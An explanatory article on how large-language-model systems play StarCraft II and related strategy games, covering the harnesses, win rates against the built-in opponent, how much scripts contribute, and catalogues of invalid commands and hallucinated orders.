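# How large language models fail as planners in real-time strategy games

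## Real-time strategy games and how a language model plays one

In a real-time strategy (RTS) computer game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time, without taking turns. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied StarCraft II more than any other RTS game. Blizzard Entertainment released it in 2010 and still revises it. Since late 2023, several research groups have used software to connect large language models, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, to RTS games and have them play one side. The models often write a strategy that an experienced player would find reasonable but still lose the match, through mistakes that recur across experiments.

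### How a match works

In the standard match, two players face each other on a map that neither can see in full. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own buildings and units. In the current version of the game, each player starts with one main building and eight workers, down from twelve workers in the previous version (Blizzard, *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*).

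Workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Buildings and units cost minerals, and the more advanced ones cost gas as well. Workers also cost minerals, so from the first seconds a player must choose between a larger income later and a larger army now.

Units cost money and also take up supply, a capacity that certain buildings raise to a maximum of 200. The Protoss main building, the Nexus, provides 13 supply (15 before the patch), and a building called a Pylon adds 8. A supply block occurs when a player has used all the available supply and cannot start another unit until more is ready.

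The tech tree determines which buildings and research a player needs before making a given unit or upgrade. The Immortal, an armoured Protoss walker, is made at a Robotics Facility, which requires a Cybernetics Core, which requires a Gateway. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports when a language-model system placed these orders in one match: the Gateway at 1:11, the Core at 2:01, the Robotics Facility at 4:01 and the first Immortal at 5:38. To order an Immortal in the sixth minute, a player has to be building towards it by the second minute. A build order is a planned sequence of such steps, with their timing.

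The fog of war hides most of what the opponent does, because a player sees only what is within sight of their own units and buildings. To find out whether the enemy is preparing an early attack or a second base, a player has to scout, which means sending a unit to look and possibly losing it. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI research, reduces victory to four steps: accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. In practice, a player who sees no way to recover usually leaves the game, which also counts as a loss. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

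The game keeps running while a player thinks. At the usual competitive speed, it updates 22.4 times per second. Human players issue between 30 and 300 actions per minute, and professionals sometimes exceed 500.

### The game as a decision process

The standard mathematical description of acting without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In words: the world is in some state, and the player cannot see that state, only an observation that depends on it. The player acts, the world moves to a new state, and the player receives a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action and not on how the world got there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, write the process as a tuple:

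⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

S, A and Ω are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, O(o | s′, a) is the probability of then observing o, and R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

Zhang and colleagues also give a complete example of an observation o, taken three minutes and 28 seconds into a match between two Terran players. One player has 215 minerals, 77 gas and 26 workers, and is using 35 of 46 supply. This player's Siege Tank, a mobile artillery unit, is moving near the enemy base, where the player can see a worker, two Marines and several buildings. Two more enemy buildings appear only as "snapshots" because the player saw them earlier but fog now hides them.

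The state s also contains everything else, such as how many minerals the opponent has saved, what the enemy Factory is producing, and where the rest of the enemy army is. An action a is an order such as "Barracks 37, train a Marine" or "Hellion 70, move to (18, 20)". A Hellion is a fast, light vehicle. T determines whether the Hellion survives the trip, and O determines what the player sees on arrival. In the simplest scoring, R is 0 until the match ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

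The player needs a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ). When the only reward comes at the end, that sum has a single nonzero term, which in a fifteen-minute match arrives some 20,000 game updates after the start. Because many states can produce the same observation, a good policy has to use everything the player has seen so far, for instance through a belief state (the player's probabilities over the possible hidden states).

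The POMDP tuple simplifies the game by treating the opponent as part of the transition function T. Both players choose actions, so a strict treatment would model a two-player game. The simplification works as long as the opponent's habits stay fixed. An opponent who plays differently changes T, and a policy that won before may stop winning.

### One decision from start to finish

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text, so it cannot click on a building in the game directly. Every experiment therefore needs a harness, the software around the model that turns game state into input, turns output into commands, and supplies memory, tools and scripts.

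*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, the first widely used harness of this kind. A decision it reports from 46 seconds into a match shows how the parts work. The model plays Protoss against a Zerg opponent.

The harness first reads the game state through a programming interface and converts it to text. At this moment the player has 15 workers, 105 minerals, one Nexus, one Pylon and two gas buildings. Supply capacity is 23, with 7 free, and no enemy is in sight.

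The model answers with a page of structured analysis. It places the match in the early game, recommends a bigger economy and more workers, and suggests scouting because there is no information about the enemy. This advice is sound but generic. The analysis also lists an army supply of 16, but there is no army and 16 is the total supply in use. The answer ends with five numbered decisions: build a Nexus, build a Pylon, build a Gateway, train a Probe (the Protoss worker) and send a Probe to scout.

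Next, a small program searches the answer for command names, matches them against the list of permitted commands and puts them in a queue. The model's command specifies only that a Pylon should be built, so a script picks the exact spot and sends a worker, called a Probe, to build it. The game then continues, and the harness reads the new state for the next round.

Given the prices, the queue looks less sensible than the analysis. Its first item, a Nexus, is also the most expensive at 400 minerals. A Gateway costs 150, a Pylon 100 and a Probe 50, so with 105 minerals the player could buy only the Pylon or two Probes. The scouting trip is free.

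Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, a set of tests in the open-source RTS game Beyond All Reason, put the same cycle into symbols:

oₜ = (vₜ, W(sₜ)),  aₜ = π(oₜ | K),  sₜ₊₁ ← Env(sₜ, aₜ)

Here vₜ is images of the map, W is the program that extracts text from the state, K is background knowledge about the game that the model receives each time, and Env is the game engine together with the scripts that carry out orders. An error can arise at any of these points. W may omit information the model needs, π may choose badly, and Env may be unable to execute aₜ.

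Newer harnesses change how the model chooses a command. In Ma and colleagues' *JEV-Star*, the harness lists commands that look feasible at that moment, and a fast model, JEV, picks one by its identifier. Every minute or so, a slower, more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, writes a plan that stays in force from one of JEV's choices to the next.

### Macro, micro and the clock

Players divide the work of a match into macro and micro. Macro covers economy, production and overall strategy. Micro means controlling where individual units go and when they act, such as pulling a damaged tank out of range before it is destroyed. Most language-model systems put the model in charge of macro and leave much or all of the micro to scripts, so their wins are partly due to the scripts.

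*JEV-Star* shows how much it matters which decisions are left to the models, because it tested the same pair of models in two settings. When game code placed the buildings and carried out army orders, the system won all four of its full matches against opponents without unfair advantages. When the models had to choose every unit's move in small set-piece battles, it won 7 out of 105. The two results aren't directly comparable because the opponents and tasks differ, but the gap is very large.

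Experiments also differ in whether the game stops while the model computes its answer (paused play) or continues (running-clock play). Zhang and colleagues describe pausing as the common practice, and they pause in their own tests. Their full system, which has a second model predict the consequences of an order before the game receives it, took an average of 11.6 seconds per decision in one set of matches. In running-clock play, the game would have updated about 260 times in those seconds, enough for a skirmish to begin and end. Kim and colleagues pause the game because they want to measure the quality of decisions, not reaction speed. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a win in paused play doesn't show whether the same model could win at normal speed.

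In the full matches in *JEV-Star*, the game kept running while JEV responded. Its median response took 0.42 seconds, or roughly nine game updates. For the small battles, the same researchers went back to pausing the game and advanced it by eight updates only after the choices for all units had come in.

### The built-in opponent and its ten levels

Nearly all of these experiments test against the computer opponent that ships with StarCraft II. It follows handwritten rules and has ten difficulty levels, and it cheats at the top three. The levels have two sets of names. The original game had six settings, and according to the fan-run StarCraft Wiki, an expansion later added "Harder" and "Elite" on either side of "Very Hard" and replaced the top setting with three cheating ones. The programming interface uses its own list, given in Docs.rs' *Enum sc2_proto::sc2api::Difficulty*, which first differs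 from the game's list at level 4.

| Level | Name in the game's menu | Name in the programming interface | Unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very Easy | VeryEasy | none |
| 2 | Easy | Easy | none |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | none |
| 4 | Hard | MediumHard | none |
| 5 | Harder | Hard | none |
| 6 | Very Hard | Harder | none |
| 7 | Elite | VeryHard | none |
| 8 | Cheater (Vision) | CheatVision | sees the opponent's units |
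| 9 | Cheater (Resources) | CheatMoney | sees units, gains extra resources later on |
| 10 | Cheater (Insane) | CheatInsane | sees units, gains extra resources |

Ma and colleagues (2023) therefore use "Harder" for level 5, while Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for level 6, so only the level number reliably identifies the opponent.

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes the level 3 opponent as fairly difficult for newcomers, who usually need several hours of practice with the genre to beat it. Level 7 is much stronger but still far from an expert. Vinyals and colleagues warned early on that handwritten rules produce narrow strategies that an opponent can easily exploit.

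Language models have now beaten the game's built-in opponent at level 7, the highest level at which it doesn't cheat. The system in *JEV-Star* won one match at level 5, one at level 6 and two at level 7, too few to estimate a win rate. At level 8, the same system lost in just over ten minutes without ordering an attack.

### Why researchers tried language models at all

Years earlier, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) had described a different kind of program that reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from the results of many matches. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* placed it in the top 0.15 percent of the 90,000 players on the European servers.

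AlphaStar was trained on a huge number of human games and through a compute-intensive league of programs playing one another. A language model already knows something about StarCraft from its training text, and it can play without any training on the game itself, as both models in *JEV-Star* did.

The other attraction is that a language model gives reasons that people can read. Five minutes into one of the 2023 matches, a model noted that its Zerg opponent had built a Roach Warren, concluded that an early attack with Roaches (a sturdy ground unit) was likely, and ordered defensive buildings. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a match in which AlphaStar failed to prepare for an air raid, with nothing in writing to explain why. A stated reason need not be the real cause of the order that follows it. It does let a researcher set the plan beside the match and look for the place where they separate,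 and a few kinds of failure turn up there again and again:

- The model issues an invalid command, one that the harness cannot parse or the game cannot execute in its current state.
- Production stalls because supply has run out, resources are short or a required building is missing.
- The plan covers the enemy units in view and ignores the ones in the fog.
- The order arrives after the situation it was meant for has passed.
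- The model drops its plan halfway through the match, or several models sharing one army pull in different directions.

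## What the model decides and what scripts do for it

How often a model makes each of these mistakes depends on what it has to decide. If it only names a building and a script picks the location, the model can't place the building badly. Three harnesses from 2023 and 2024 divided the work between the model and scripts differently. One of them, LLM-PySC2, can switch between divisions, which allows a direct test of how much the division matters.

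### TextStarCraft II: the model names the order

In TextStarCraft II, the model makes only the macro decisions: what to train, build and research, and when to scout. Ma and colleagues left the rest, including the choice of targets in a fight, to Python scripts.

Asking the model for a decision at every step of the game would be slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues therefore devised a procedure they call Chain of Summarization, which consults the model only once every K steps. They took the idea partly from the cache, where a computer keeps data it will soon need again, and partly from frame skipping, the practice in reinforcement learning of choosing a new action only every few frames. One round goes as follows:

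1. The harness collects K raw observations o₁, …, o_K in a queue. At the start of a match it fills the queue with K copies of the first observation.
2. It condenses each observation separately, ôᵢ = SF(oᵢ). SF stands for single-frame summarization. A language model can do this step, but the experiments mostly used filtering rules, which are faster.
3. It merges the condensed observations into one summary of the period, σ = MF(ô₁, …, ô_K), where MF is multi-frame summarization.
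4. The model reasons about the summary in writing, v = CoT(σ). CoT stands for chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text v runs from an overview of the situation through both sides' strategies to suggestions and decisions.
5. An extractor finds K actions in that text, (a₁, …, a_K) = Ex(v). It looks for set patterns and also searches for the permitted command most similar to what the model wrote.
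6. The harness puts the K actions in a second queue and carries out one per step while it gathers new observations for the next round.

This lets the model roughly keep pace with the game, but it commits to all K actions before it has seen the effect of the first.

The model's orders contain little detail, as a round from late in one match shows. At 15:27 the model has six bases and seven Void Rays (flying warships), and it can see 32 enemy units, mostly ground troops. It writes a page of analysis and recommends keeping control of the air while adding a ground army. It then gives five orders, none of which includes a location or a target: train a Stalker (a walker that shoots from a distance), train an Immortal, build a Gateway, build a Shield Battery, and expand to a new base.

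Ma and colleagues ran 20 matches per model against the level 5 opponent. GPT-4 won 12 and GPT-3.5 won 11, followed by Gemini Pro with 5, GLM-4 with 4 and Claude 2.1 with 3. The version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced no usable commands. Ma and colleagues describe all the commercial models as "capable of defeating" level 5, including Claude 2.1, which lost 17 of its 20 matches.

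They then trained several small open models on the logs of GPT-3.5's matches, leaving out the written reasoning for lack of computing power. One of these, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, won 8 of 20 matches, three fewer than GPT-3.5, a gap that chance could easily produce over so few matches. The small models mostly just mass-produced Stalkers, which suggests that beating level 5 in this harness depends more on steady production and competent scripts than on strategic thought. Small models trained on every logged match won 28 of 100, while those trained only on the wins that made the fullest use of supply won 54 of 100.

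### The prompt comparison

Ma and colleagues kept the scripts and the model the same but tried two sets of instructions. GPT-3.5, playing Protoss against Zerg, won much more often with one set than with the other.

| Opponent level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 87.5% | 66.67% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 50% | 8.33% |

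The simple prompt calls for a summary under five headings: the situation, the stage of the game, the player's strategy, the enemy's strategy and the key information. The detailed prompt adds a review of units, economy and technology, a reminder specific to the player's race, and suggestions for improvement. It ends with a request for K specific decisions from the list of permitted actions and a warning against actions that aren't currently feasible.

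Ma and colleagues conclude that a prompt should reproduce the thought process of an experienced player. That may be right, but the simple prompt, as printed, also contains no request for decisions and no mention of the action list. A model with only those instructions has been told to write a commentary, and it is unclear where its orders would come from. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of better analysis from the benefit of requesting an order. It does show that changing only the wording, with the same model and scripts, can raise the result at level 5 from no wins to wins in half the matches. The level 6 figure is much weaker evidence, since a single win in twelve matches would give 8.33%.

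### Matches against people

The fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters also played against people in real time on home computers, where it needed only 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. It played ten matches against each person, always as Protoss against Zerg. It won all ten against a newcomer, five against a player in Gold (the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues), and none against a Grandmaster or a professional.

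Ma and colleagues describe this as performance on a par with Gold-level players, based on ten matches against one such player. The player had to place every building and control every fight by hand while also thinking about strategy, whereas the model had scripts for placement and targeting. An even score therefore means that the model and its scripts together were about as strong as that player. The model's strategic judgment could have been much worse than the player's, with the scripts making up the difference.

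### SwarmBrain: slow planners and fast reflexes

*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) relies more on scripts. It plays Zerg and uses two language-model calls on top of a layer of quick rules.

The first call goes to the Overmind Brain, a planner that writes a strategy in ordinary language. Its input includes its earlier strategies, the known units and buildings of both sides, any fighting in progress, and a map. The map is a network of mineral fields with labels such as A1 for the player's main base and B1 for the enemy's. The second call goes to the SC2 Brain, which translates the strategy into commands with slots for the unit, the action and the target. For example, a command can send an Overlord, a slow flying unit that provides supply, from A1 to scout B1. A program called the Command Center then reads the slots and holds each command until the player meets its requirements.

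Between the planner's answers, a component called the Swarm ReflexNet runs the units. It consists of state machines, so each unit is in one of a few states and switches between them under fixed conditions. A Drone, the Zerg worker, normally gathers resources. If a small enemy force attacks, say up to three Marines, just enough of the nearest Drones fight back to outmatch it, so the others can keep mining. Against a stronger force, the Drones flee. Zerglings, which are small, fast, close-range fighters, attack enemy soldiers first and then workers. If a group of one to four Zerglings comes under fire away from the main battle, it runs back to friendly troops.

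Shao and colleagues tried to give the model finer control by having it command each Zergling separately, by identification number. It did this poorly, so they went back to giving one order to the whole group. They also chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 for both calls to the model. GPT-4 read the game more accurately but took about twice as long, and some units under attack got help too late.

SwarmBrain played 30 matches at each of the first five levels, winning every match at levels 1 to 4 and 23 of 30 at level 5. In three of the seven losses, the scripts failed to carry out commands correctly. Two more losses came from strategic mistakes that ruined the economy, such as building an extra base at the wrong time. In the last two, the late-game army was wrong for the tanks and aircraft it met. All the matches took place on one map, from the same starting corner, against Terran.

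It is hard to tell how much of that record is due to the ReflexNet's rules. Shao and colleagues show only one scene with the ReflexNet switched off, in which the Zerglings attack supply depots and barracks and ignore the workers mining beside them. With it switched on, they attack the workers, which hurts the opponent far more. This clear improvement in tactics came from the rules rather than a prompt, but Shao and colleagues report no matches without the ReflexNet that would measure its effect.

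### LLM-PySC2: the model also gets the coordinates

In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) objected that TextStarCraft II and SwarmBrain had removed most of what makes StarCraft difficult. They built a harness on DeepMind's interface to the game and turned its roughly 500 functions into more than 100 text actions for the Protoss alone. Many of these actions need a position on the screen, a position on the small overview map, or the tag of a particular unit. To build a Pylon, for example, the model must also give a location, such as [15, 3].

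Several copies of the model share the work, each with its own role and its own part of the information. A Commander directs the whole army, and up to ten CombatGroup agents lead particular types of unit. A Developer handles training and research, and a Builder moves a worker and chooses where buildings go.

Researchers can let scripts do either half of the detailed work. "Easy control" removes the CombatGroups, and the Commander chooses from a few orders for the whole army, such as attack, defend, retreat or send a unit to scout. "Easy build" removes the Builder, and the program places whatever the Developer orders. Li and colleagues tested three combinations with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, and ran 12 full matches for each combination at each level.

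| Who does the detailed work | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts control units and place buildings | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Model controls units, scripts place buildings | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scripts control units, model places buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At level 3, the model went from eleven wins in twelve to none when it took over either job. It might still win occasionally, since a system with a true win rate of 20% would lose twelve straight games about 7% of the time. But luck can't plausibly explain a drop from 92% to zero in both cases. The model and the opponent were the same in every row. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can win complex scenarios but don't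 consistently make correct decisions, especially with the full set of actions.

### The errors behind the fall

When the model controlled the units, scripts still placed the buildings. Li and colleagues report that the economy and the army grew just as before, but the model lost the matches in combat.

In one example, at 6:43, two Zealots (Protoss close-combat soldiers) have run into the enemy army. The report to the CombatGroup agent lists nine Stalkers, three Zealots, two Adepts and a Sentry, all close by, along with one worker. The agent's analysis describes the fight as one against two Zealots and the Sentry, which has 26 health points left, and leaves the Stalkers for later. The agent decides to finish off the Sentry and then the worker. Li and colleagues comment that it should have retreated, because two Zealots had no chance of killing anything under that much fire. The agent had all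 the numbers it needed but focused on the Sentry's low health, which made an attack look attractive. It also wrote the attack command incorrectly.

The scripted alternative, easy control, is cruder, but it keeps the army together. In one printed log from a match with easy control, the Commander repeats "all units defend" and "all units attack" throughout, with an occasional scouting trip. Each attack order sends the whole army to the same place at the same time, and the game's own unit behaviour chooses targets along the way. Under full control, each type of unit has its own agent, so two or three Zealots can more easily end up alone in front of an enemy army. The slow pace of orders may also have hurt full control. In one full-match prompt, the agent can give each team at most three actions to cover the next ten seconds.

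Li and colleagues also tested six models in small set-piece battles with no economy. In one, three Stalkers face three Zealots. Stalkers can shoot from a distance and Zealots can't, so a human player would step back, shoot and step back again. The models left their Stalkers standing still while the Zealots killed them. None of the six models, including GPT-4o, won a battle.

Placing buildings went wrong for a different reason. A Protoss building needs free ground and, in most cases, power from a finished Pylon nearby. The Builder often chose spots that were dangerous or that the game rejected. In one printed answer, the player has 3,850 unspent minerals, enough for 25 Gateways, and an earlier attempt to build a Gateway has just failed. The Builder writes that a Pylon at [12, 14] is 89% complete and that it should wait for the Pylon before building anything else in that area, but in the same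 answer it orders a Cybernetics Core at [12, 15] and a Gateway at [12, 16]. Both buildings cover three cells by three, so they would overlap each other and the Pylon.

For every building, the model had to work out from a list of coordinates and an image whether two squares overlapped, which a few lines of code can check. In another match the Builder kept squeezing buildings in around the first base and never sent a worker to the second, which had plenty of room. Without enough Gateways the army stays small, and the opponent can win with simple tactics. Using a separate Builder also adds a step where messages can get lost, because the Developer has to ask it for every building.

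### What a win rate measures

If a is the model's order and s the current state, the game receives

u = f(a, s)

where f is the scripts. The win rate then depends on the pair (π, f), the model's way of choosing orders together with the scripts that carry them out. Most comparisons hold f fixed and change the model. Li and colleagues held the model fixed and changed f, and they got a larger effect than most changes of model produce.

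"The model beats level 5" therefore means little unless we know what f did. GPT-3.5 won 55% of its level 5 matches in the TextStarCraft II model comparison. It won 50% with the detailed prompt and none with the simple one. In SwarmBrain, where state machines handled reflexes, it won 77%. GPT-4o-mini won 42% or none in LLM-PySC2, depending on what moved the units and placed the buildings. The projects used different maps and races, so these figures can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they show how widely win rates vary for models of broadly the same generation against an opponent of the same level.

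Researchers who want to study strategy have good reason to let scripts handle aiming and construction, but the results then reflect the scripts as well as the model. A useful control would run the same scripts with a fixed list of orders and no model. The closest thing to that control in these experiments is the small Qwen model that mostly built Stalkers, and it did almost as well as GPT-3.5.

### Later systems

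Most of the later work limited the model to macro decisions. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests in twelve video games, gives the model 72 named actions in StarCraft II and pauses the game while the model generates its response. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all their matches against the built-in opponent, GPT-4o-mini won 75%, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 won half, and GPT-5 and o3-mini won a quarter. All eight open models lost every match. Human novices won a third of their matches.

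These results don't show that GPT-5 plays worse than the older GPT-4o. No model played more than four matches, and Park and colleagues had chosen the sequence of reasoning steps for each game by testing which one worked best with GPT-4o. Their tests show how much that sequence can matter. GPT-4o won half its matches when it answered directly, none when it only reviewed its previous actions first, half when it only planned first, and all of them when it did both. When the models played one another, one match per pair, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had never beaten the built-in opponent did as well as GPT-4o.

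*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) also presents macro decisions as its system's strength. It extends the tests to all three races, with 20 same-race matches for each. The opponent was set to the "Harder" difficulty, which can mean level 5 or level 6 depending on the list of difficulty names.

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to scripts. The language model talks with a human player, recommends a ready-made strategy and adjusts it on request. A behaviour tree, a program that checks a branching set of conditions to pick the next action, issues the commands in the game. The player keeps the mouse and keyboard and can step in at any time. Twelve people, from newcomers to Grandmasters, each played three matches with this help and three without it against the level 6 opponent. Ma and colleagues report that newcomers benefited most. The player, the behaviour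 tree and the language model all contribute to a win, and the model may contribute the least.

Results have clearly improved since 2023 for systems in which the model makes only macro decisions. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up in TextStarCraft II, *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*, which was the first to defeat the Elite opponent (level 7), according to its title. The system in *JEV-Star* (2026) has also beaten level 7, and scripts did the detailed work in both systems. It is uncertain how much of the progress comes from better models, because the harnesses improved too. The 2025 paper credits a prompt in its title, and the harness in *JEV-Star* screens the commands before the model chooses.

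Newer models have changed much less about the control of individual units. Ma and colleagues recorded 7 wins in 105 small battles for JEV with GPT-6 Astra as its planner, and several were narrow, with one to three units left alive. JEV without the planner won three battles. The planner didn't help on a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, where JEV won twice by itself and once with GPT-6 Astra's plans, though with so few wins the difference could be luck.

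## Invalid commands

An invalid command is an order that the game cannot carry out, whereas an order based on a misjudged battle may still be valid. An invalid command usually has no effect, so the money stays unspent or the unit stands still. Unless the harness reports the failure, the model makes its next plan as if the order had gone through.

### Five checks between the model and the game

A command a has to pass five checks before it can take effect in state s:

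valid(a, s) = F(a) × K(a) × E(a, s) × P(a, s) × L(a, s)

Each factor is 1 if the command passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the command invalid. F stands for a readable format, K for a known action, E for units and targets that exist and suit the action, P for prerequisites and cost, and L for a legal position. F and K depend only on what the model wrote. E, P and L depend on the true game state when the command arrives, but the model has only an observation, which may be incomplete or out of date.

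A model's reply must first be in a format the game can read. LLM-PySC2 searches the reply for an action name followed by its arguments, such as a unit's ID tag, and ignores the rest of the text. If several attempts produce no usable reply, it uses a default action. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game that requires every reply to include a block of JSON, a common notation for structured data. In 54 matches, the models sent 79 replies with malformed JSON, 48 of them from two versions of one model, Kimi. The game prompts the model again after such a reply, so the model loses time but not a turn.

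A readable command can still name an action that doesn't exist. In one SwarmBrain decision printed by Shao and colleagues, a Terran army is approaching location A4. The planner suggests having nearby Overlords watch the area, and the second model call translates this into (Overlords, A4) → (Coordinate) → (A4). StarCraft II has no order called "coordinate", and the state report lists no Overlords at A4.

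The units named in a command must exist and belong to the right side. In the LLM-PySC2 match where two Zealots ran into a whole army, the agent's attack command had one slot for the player's own unit and another for the target. The agent put the enemy Sentry's tag in both slots, which, taken literally, ordered the Sentry to attack itself. The agent's next command made the same mistake with an enemy worker.

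The unit must also be able to hit its target. Li and colleagues show Zealots receiving an order to attack a Raven, an aircraft they can't reach. In another example, an agent has to kill Zerg workers with three Phoenixes, aircraft that can't attack anything on the ground. A Phoenix can lift a worker into the air with a beam, and the agent had just used the beam to kill one. In its next answer, it ordered plain attacks on three workers still on the ground.

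Commands can also be invalid because the player lacks the prerequisites or resources for them. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* includes a plan by DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for a player with 175 minerals. The model correctly identifies this as enough for a Stalker at 125 or a Zealot at 100. It then orders one of each, for a total of 225, although its instructions prohibit commands whose combined cost exceeds what the player has.

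The last check is whether the position is valid. The Builder in LLM-PySC2 failed this check when it ordered buildings that overlapped. Harnesses sometimes make it needlessly hard to choose a valid position. Near the edge of the map, the prompt for the Phoenixes gives 0 to 11 as the legal range for the horizontal screen coordinate but lists two of them at 12.

### Three kinds of hallucination

The checks show where a command fails but not why the model wrote it. Li and colleagues describe three kinds of hallucination, a general term for model output that conflicts with the model's input, with the facts or with the context:

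- An input-conflicting hallucination produces an invalid action.
- In a fact-conflicting hallucination, the model takes allied units for enemies.
- In a context-conflicting hallucination, the model takes screen coordinates for minimap coordinates.

A coordinate mix-up can pass all five checks. In LLM-PySC2, screen coordinates usually run from 0 to 23, while coordinates on the minimap, a small overview of the whole battlefield, run up to 64. The position [12, 12] is legal in both systems but refers to a different place in each. In one example, an agent tasked with going to [32, 32] on the minimap casts Psionic Storm, a spell that damages everything in a small area, in the wrong place. The game executes the order, so it returns no error message.

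Li and colleagues mention that models sometimes damaged their own side, but none of their ten worked examples shows a model mistaking an ally for an enemy. The closest is the command to the Sentry, which makes the opposite mistake and names an enemy where the player's own unit should be. In at least half of the examples, the game could carry out the orders but they were bad decisions, such as having three Zealots fight five long-range units. "Hallucination" here therefore covers a good deal of poor judgment as well as invalid commands.

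### SwarmBrain's opening orders

Shao and colleagues also publish a complete list of orders from the start of a match, when the player has twelve Drones, one Overlord and one Hatchery (the Zerg main building) at A1. The planner has to write twenty instructions at once, numbered 0 to 19, and the second model call rewrites each as a command. The player can't afford most of them yet, so the harness holds those for later.

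Order 6 tells a Drone at A2 to build an Extractor, which collects gas. A2 has no Drones because the player has no base there until order 5 builds one, so the script takes a Drone from another location.

Order 10 is a speed upgrade for Roaches at the Roach Warren. The upgrade exists in StarCraft II as Glial Reconstitution, but players can research it only after upgrading a Hatchery to a Lair. The order came too early, because the model's list doesn't include a Lair until order 13. Shao and colleagues call the order a misunderstanding on the model's part and incorrectly write that the Roach Warren provides no such upgrade.

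A harness should keep a premature order for later and drop an impossible one. If its rules leave out a real upgrade, it will reject valid orders for that upgrade for the whole match, and these rejections will look like the model's mistakes in the log.

The list contains other errors that Shao and colleagues don't discuss. The planner's order 9 is for Roaches, but the translation turns it into a second request for the speed upgrade. No other order on the list produces Roaches, so the player would spend resources speeding up units it doesn't have.

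Four more orders name the wrong producer. One has a Drone train another Drone, and another has the Lair build a Spire, which unlocks flying units. In the game, larvae turn into Drones and Drones turn into buildings. A script can work out what these orders mean, because there is only one way to get a Drone or a Spire. It can't recover the missing Roaches, because the translated list has no trace of the planner's request for them.

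### How often it happens

Age of LLM, published in June 2026, is turn-based rather than real-time, so a slow answer does no harm, but it does have production, resources and fog of war. Two models play against each other on a grid of 13 by 7 cells, and each can take up to three actions per turn. Most matches end when one side launches a nuclear bomb, though tanks can also destroy the enemy base. If an action breaks the rules, the game discards it but still counts it toward the three.

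Ricci had 15 models play 54 matches and take 5,258 actions, of which the game rejected 295, or 5.6%. On average, each player took about 49 actions in a match and had between two and three of them rejected.

| Reason for rejection | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cell is out of the player's sight | 101 | 34.2% |
| The unit doesn't exist or isn't the player's | 55 | 18.6% |
| The cell already has a building | 35 | 11.9% |
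| The unit can't move that far | 22 | 7.5% |
| There is no valid enemy target in the cell | 14 | 4.7% |
| The action is unknown | 14 | 4.7% |
| A ground unit can't move onto a building | 13 | 4.4% |
| The target is out of range or behind an obstacle | 11 | 3.7% |
| Another unit occupies the destination | 11 | 3.7% |
| Mountains block the way | 9 | 3.1% |
| The player can't afford it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Other | 7 | 2.4% |

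Ricci attributes about 58% of the illegal actions to losing track of hidden or changed state. This figure combines illegal actions involving cells out of sight, missing units and missing targets. In this view, the rate of illegal actions measures how accurate a model's belief state is.

That makes sense for a command to a unit that has already died, but it is less convincing for commands to build on cells out of sight, the largest group. The instructions say that players can build only on cells they can currently see, and a model that ignores this rule gets the same error as one that has lost track of what it can see. The sequence of actions can also cause the error. The game carries them out one by one, so if a player moves a scout away and then tries to build on a cell that only the scout could see, the command fails.

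The share of illegal actions ranged from 1.1% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6% for Grok 4.3, with an overall average of 5.6%. The results leave open whether illegal actions are linked to losing. Grok lost all four of its matches, but Gemini won only two of five, and GPT-5.5 won all seven with a rate equal to the average. Across the 15 models, the correlation between illegal actions and points per match was r = −0.35 (p = 0.20). If there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about one time in five. Some models played as few as three matches, and the models faced different opponents.

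*TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) measures invalid actions in a tower defence game, a simpler genre related to RTS. The player builds towers beside fixed roads to stop waves of enemies and commands a few soldiers. Each action consists of two coordinates and one of twelve action types. An action is invalid if, for instance, it puts a tower where there is no building site or costs more gold than the player has.

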